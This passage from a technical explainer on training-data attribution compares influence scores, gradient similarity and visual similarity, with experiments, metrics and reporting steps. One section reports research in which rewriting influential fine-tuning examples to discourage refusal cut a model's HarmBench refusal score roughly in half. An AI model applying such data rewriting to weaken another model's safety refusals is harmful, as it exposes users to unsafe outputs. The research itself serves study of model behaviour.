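| Influence function | Passed | 37% | 31% |
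| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 70% | 40% |
| Relative influence | Passed | 78% | 66% |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

The influence function did badly because a few training examples with extremely long gradients ranked first for almost any query. On CIFAR-10, one truck was the top-ranked example for an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, although the cosine between the truck and each query was only about 0.0001. Relative influence and the cosine of gradients, which correct for length, did much better.

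The cosine of gradients also has a built-in advantage in the same-class test. For logistic regression, it equals the cosine between the inputs multiplied by the cosine between the model's errors. The error is negative or zero for an example's own label and positive or zero for every other label. If two examples have the same label, these signs match, so the cosine between their errors can't be negative, as it can be when the labels differ.

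A high score on the class tests does not show that the chosen example mattered to the model. For three CIFAR-10 trucks, the cosine of gradients returned another truck with a gradient length of 0.0008. For a cat, a bird and a horse, the dot product's top example was a truck with a gradient length of 112.8. The truck chosen by cosine is the more sensible explanation, but deleting it would hardly change the model. The same-class test would also count a dog that supports the label "fish" as a failure, even if retraining confirmed its effect. Hanawa and colleagues therefore treat the class tests as checks of plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is, and only the randomised-model test as a check of faithfulness.

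Even that test is easy to pass, since random numbers would also give uncorrelated rankings. But it is useful when the filter uses an external distance such as DreamSim, because the trained and randomised models then share the same candidates. If the filter keeps $k$ candidates and the explanation shows $m$ of them, two unrelated rankings will share, on average, a fraction $m/k$ of the examples shown. If five examples are shown, replacing the trained model with an untrained one would leave an average of half of them unchanged with ten candidates, and 5% with 100. A small $k$ therefore makes an explanation less dependent on the model, whatever the quality of the influence scores.

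### Removing neighbours and retraining

A direct test of the reply is to delete a query's nearest neighbours, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, did this for 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured distance in the network's last layer. The nearest neighbour's label matched the network's prediction for 99.8% of MNIST images and 88% of CIFAR-10 images.

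For comparison, they deleted the most influential training examples instead. To save computing time, they used only 100 test images, searched for influential examples among 1,000 training images, and froze all the network's weights except the last layer's. The table shows how often the predicted label changed after they deleted one to 20 examples and retrained the network.

| What they deleted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
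|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, most influential | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |
| MNIST, nearest neighbours | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, most influential | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment can't show that neighbours and influential examples matter equally, although they appear to. Deleting one CIFAR-10 image out of 50,000 is very unlikely to change a fifth of all predictions, and deleting 20 had no more effect than deleting one. The loss also fell for about 70% of the CIFAR-10 queries after their neighbours were deleted, but it should have risen if the neighbours had been helping. Most of the changes probably come from differences between training runs. Yadav and Chaudhuri didn't report how many labels change when the model is retrained on the full data, which would have shown this directly.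 They attribute the similarity between the two methods to the small pool in which they searched for influential examples.

More recent experiments control for this variation. *LoRIF* (2026) tests single deletions with 50 random seeds. For each seed, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 1,024 text sequences, then trained 50 more models that each lacked one sequence. All 51 models started from the same parameters and processed the data in the same order, so the deletion was the main difference between them. The researchers picked the 50 sequences at random before calculating any influence scores, so the test covers ordinary examples as well as top-ranked ones. It took 2,550 training runs, which is practical only for a small model and dataset.

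In Barshan and colleagues' MNIST experiment, which also kept the seed fixed, the most influential examples mattered more than the nearest neighbours. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reports a similar result, from a small experiment, for examples that matter little. The researchers removed 100 of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, retrained the model, and checked whether it still classified the removed images correctly. It usually classified more of them correctly when they had been chosen by low influence than by cosine similarity. So similarity is related to influence, but it is less reliable for finding the examples that matter most and least.

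### Visual similarity as an attribution method

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest support for the reply in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*. Without using the explained model, they took embeddings from MoCo, a network that learns from images without labels, and compared the query only with training images of its own class. They trained a linear classifier to separate the query from those images, then ranked the images by their distance from the classifier's boundary. This gives more weight to the features that distinguish the query from the rest of its class.

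The researchers looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make an average retrained network misclassify a given test image, and repeated this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared their ranking of training images with those from datamodels and TRAK, an attribution method that compresses gradients and averages the results over several trained models.

With at most 1,280 removals, the similarity ranking found such a set for 55% of the test images, compared with 31% for datamodels built from 10,000 trained networks and 28% for TRAK with 20 networks. Singla and colleagues also changed the labels of top-ranked images to the query's second most likely class. Fewer than 30 wrong labels flipped the prediction for 47% of the test images, close to the 50% for datamodels built from 300,000 networks. These largest datamodels did better than the similarity ranking at removal.

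This is good evidence that a prediction depends heavily on similar training images as a group, but weaker evidence about the handful of examples in an explanation. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so removing 1,280 takes away about a quarter of the query's class. For test images whose predictions could be flipped by removing fewer than 200 training images, the cosine of gradients worked better than visual similarity.

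The method would also fail the randomised-model test completely, because it gives the same ranking for every model. A ranking can therefore predict the effects of removing data without depending on the model under examination. These predictions work because different networks learn much the same things from the same training photographs. When Singla and colleagues switched from ResNet-9 to MobileNetV2, their ranking still predicted the effects of removal well. But such a ranking can't provide evidence about whether one particular model has picked up an unusual shortcut.

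Newer results on image generators are mixed. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) divides the training images into 12 groups and retrains a generator without each group in turn. DINOv2 embedding similarity predicted the effects of removal better than CLIP embedding similarity, even when CLIP had defined the groups. With the CLIP-defined groups, CLIP's nearest-image method correctly identified the most important group for 17.8% of generated images and gradient similarity did so for 13.3%. Both beat the 8.3% expected from guessing but were wrong most of the time.

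*GUDA* (2026) also attributes generated images to groups of training images. In its experiments, CLIP similarity sometimes ranked the groups competitively but was usually weaker at identifying the most important one. An explanation that shows only a few examples depends mostly on the top of the ranking, so this weakness matters more for a filter than the overall ranking does.

A fast search can also use the model's own features. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) trained compact embeddings from an image generator's internal activations to reproduce the rankings of a slower gradient-based method. In retraining tests on three datasets, the embeddings kept most of the slower method's accuracy and took milliseconds per query. Nearest neighbours in this space are better evidence of influence than neighbours from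 an external network, but the embeddings aren't trained to match human judgements of visual similarity.

The evidence for text conflicts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies in which BM25, which only matches words, beat influence methods at finding the training passages that state a fact. But a passage can state a fact without being the one the model learned it from. Yu and colleagues point out that the benchmarks behind the conflicting results differ in training text, queries and task, so nobody can tell which difference explains the conflict.

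### Scoring a selection without retraining

In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth evaluate the selected examples together instead of scoring each one separately. They ask how well the examples' gradients can be combined to reproduce the query's gradient. Let $g_q$ be the query's gradient and $g_1,\dots,g_k$ the gradients of the selected examples. The combination is a weighted average, so the weights $t_i$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The selection relevance score compares the squared length of the query's gradient with the squared error of the reconstruction, averaged over queries:

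$$\xi=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g_q\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|g_q-\sum_i t_i g_i\bigr\|^2}.$$

They report it in decibels, as $10\log_{10}\xi$. A score of 0 dB means the examples do no better than a gradient of zero, and a negative score means they do worse.

In the earlier two-parameter case, the query has gradient $(1,0)$. The typical example $(0.9,0.1)$ leaves a squared error of 0.02 and scores 17 dB, while the outlier $(6,8)$ leaves a squared error of 89 and scores −19.5 dB. An example with a gradient of almost zero scores about 0 dB, although it provides no information about the prediction.

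Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a large set of instructions and answers. They then explained 1,000 outputs using a random sample of about 86,600 training examples. They compared BM25 with two gradient-based influence methods, DataInf and LESS. The table gives the scores for selections of ten examples. The range covers both gradient-based methods.

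| Selection | Gradient-based influence | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked examples (largest absolute score) | −22.9 to −22.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
| AIDE, without its parts for classification | −20.7 to −20.4 dB | 22.1 dB |
| Best coverage of the top 100 | −19.5 to −19.3 dB | 15.5 dB |
| Random examples | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Lowest-ranked examples | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

Choosing the most influential examples thus gave much worse results than choosing at random. The coverage method picks examples that together represent the top 100, which avoids picking several versions of the same prompt. It improved the gradient-based selections by about 3 dB, but they still scored far below random ones. For BM25, balancing rank and coverage worked best and raised the score to 30 dB.

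A score of −22.9 dB means that the squared error is almost 200 times the squared length of the query's gradient. Because the reconstruction is a weighted average, an error this large is possible only if some selected gradients are more than ten times as long as the query's. The low scores are therefore evidence that the top of the influence ranking still contains examples with very long gradients. The scores are not evidence that random examples explain the outputs, since random examples also scored below zero. The lowest-ranked examples probably came closest to 0 dB because their gradients were short. Schoenegger and Roth's explanation is instead that removing these examples would be least likely to change the model's original answer.

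The score was checked by comparing two fine-tuning runs. One trained the model for one step on the selected examples, and the other did the same on an equal number of random examples. A useful selection should raise the probability of the model's original output more than the random examples do. When the selection was the query itself, it did so in 98.5% of cases, so the check can detect a relevant example.

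The correlation between relevance and this gain in probability was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0 dB. The score can therefore help identify selections that support the output, but it is little help in choosing between two poor ones. Schoenegger and Roth call relevance necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also could not rule out that the examples BM25 found had little influence during the original training. In filtering, the score is useful for checking whether the examples that pass have gradients like the query's. A selection that looks right but scores below 0 dB needs closer inspection.

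*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) offers two checks that need only the model's predictions. Suppose an explanation shows the training example $p$ for the query $q$. Consistency is the probability that another query with the same explanation gets the same prediction as $q$. Sufficiency is the probability that a query within distance $\tau$ of $p$ gets that prediction, even if its own explanation shows a different example. If 200 test images lie within the filter's radius of $p$ and 150 get the same prediction as $q$, the sufficiency is 0.75.

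The truck that ranked first for an aeroplane, a frog and a bird would have low consistency if the model predicted all three correctly. Low sufficiency means that the model treats other inputs near the example differently, so closeness to the example doesn't account for the prediction. Both measures depend on the queries used, so a team should recompute them when the model is used in a new setting. If every query has a different explanation, consistency is automatically perfect and therefore uninformative. Neither measure establishes causation, since an image the model never trained on could score just as well.

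### Rewriting influential examples instead of deleting them

A deletion test can fail to show an effect even if the influence scores identified relevant examples, because the model may learn the same thing from the rest of the data. Luo and colleagues therefore compared deletion with a stronger change. They ranked fine-tuning data by its influence on how likely a model was to decline 300 unanswerable questions, and took the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts but rewrote the responses. Some rewritten responses declined to answer, and others answered anyway. Every run for a given model used the same settings and data order.

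In four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting and doubling examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Rewriting examples moved the models in the intended direction, and the effect was larger and lasted longer than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

The experiment was repeated on refusals of unsafe requests, using the 7-billion-parameter model. The model initially scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Deleting the top supporting examples lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the supporting examples to discourage refusal lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On another benchmark, DAN, rewriting random examples weakened refusals slightly more than rewriting the supporting ones.

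These results suggest that influence scores can identify examples relevant to a behaviour even when deleting those examples hardly changes it. But rewriting a response changes what the example teaches, so the effect of rewriting can't confirm that the original example caused the behaviour. Although a developer who wants to change a model can use the rewriting result directly, explaining the model's output by its training examples still requires evidence about the original examples.

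Luo and colleagues also tried selecting examples by a kind of similarity instead of by influence. They chose the examples whose internal representations most strongly indicated an unanswerable question, then rewrote the responses. When the new responses discouraged declining to answer, this selection worked about as well as the one based on influence. When they encouraged declining, it worked much less well, probably because many of the selected examples already contained a response that declined, which left less to change.

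### Showing similar examples without a causal claim

A developer can avoid the faithfulness objection by presenting the examples only as similar cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this for Steerling-8B, a language model that retrieves similar training text for each passage it writes. The method averages the model's internal representation over the passage, converts the average into the format of a separate search index, and returns the closest pieces of training text. The developers call it "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They don't estimate the effect of removing examples because they consider computing the inverse Hessian infeasible at their scale.

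This is a reasonable position if the reader needs comparable cases rather than causes. A doctor can check whether a patient resembles earlier patients without knowing which scans shaped the model. But the interface has to present the examples as comparable cases. Steerling's developers call the feature "training data attribution" and introduce it by asking which training examples most influenced an output, so a user who doesn't read the disclaimer may mistake the results for causes. "Similar training examples" is a safer heading than "Why the model decided this".

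A filtered influence list needs more careful wording because it supports only a limited causal claim. It is accurate to say "Among the 100 most similar training images, these had the highest estimated influence", but "These images had the most influence on the prediction" is usually false if the filter has excluded anything important.

### What to report with a filtered explanation

The following four steps let a reader judge how much the filter has left out:

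1. State the distance measure and the cut-off. Include the network and layer that produced the embeddings, the number of candidates, and any restriction to particular classes.
2. Compare the chosen examples with a random selection from the same neighbourhood. If the filter kept 100 images and the explanation shows five, draw five others at random from the same 100.
3. List the strongest examples that the filter excluded, with their labels, distances and influence scores.
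4. Give the share of absolute influence that the filter kept.

In the second step, the random set has to come from the same neighbourhood as the influential set, because a random selection from the whole dataset would mostly test whether similar examples matter more than dissimilar ones. Drawing it from the candidates tests whether the influence ranking adds anything to similarity. For a small model, the test is to delete each set in turn and retrain from the same starting parameters, as in the *LoRIF* experiment. If the difference in the query's loss averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, about 32 pairs of runs give an 80% chance of detecting it. For a large model, the one-step fine-tuning check takes much less computation. If the influential set has no more effect than the random one, there is no evidence for presenting its members as more than similar examples.

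The list in the third step would have revealed the caged cats and the aeroplanes of other shapes. End users don't need to see the list in their explanation, but whoever checks the system should. In the invented set of five examples, the filter with $k=3$ excludes E as well as the outlier A. E is only moderately far from the query and has more than twice the influence of any example that passed, so it is worth inspecting before settling on the cut-off.

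For the fourth step, let $N(q)$ be the set of candidates that pass the filter. The share is

$$\text{Share kept}=\frac{\sum_{z\in N(q)}|I(z,q)|}{\sum_{z}|I(z,q)|}.$$

In the invented set, B, C and D have absolute scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.05. These add up to 1.65, out of a total of 9.65 for all five examples, so the filter keeps 17% of the absolute influence. The sum uses absolute values because supporting and opposing scores would otherwise cancel. With their signs, the three kept scores add to 0.25, although B and C both affect the prediction.

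The share can be low even if the filter is not too strict. A alone accounts for 62% of the total, and without it the share would be 45%. The share should appear next to the list of excluded examples, so readers can see whether the missing influence belongs to one outlier or to many ordinary examples. In a large dataset, thousands of tiny, unreliable scores can also add up to much of the total. The share is easier to interpret when compared with the share that a random set of training examples of the same size would keep.

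Calculating the share requires influence scores for the whole training set, which filters like FastIF are designed to avoid computing. A developer can calculate it for a sample of a few hundred queries and report the median and lowest shares. The sample should include wrong predictions, since a hidden cue or labelling error is most likely to matter there.
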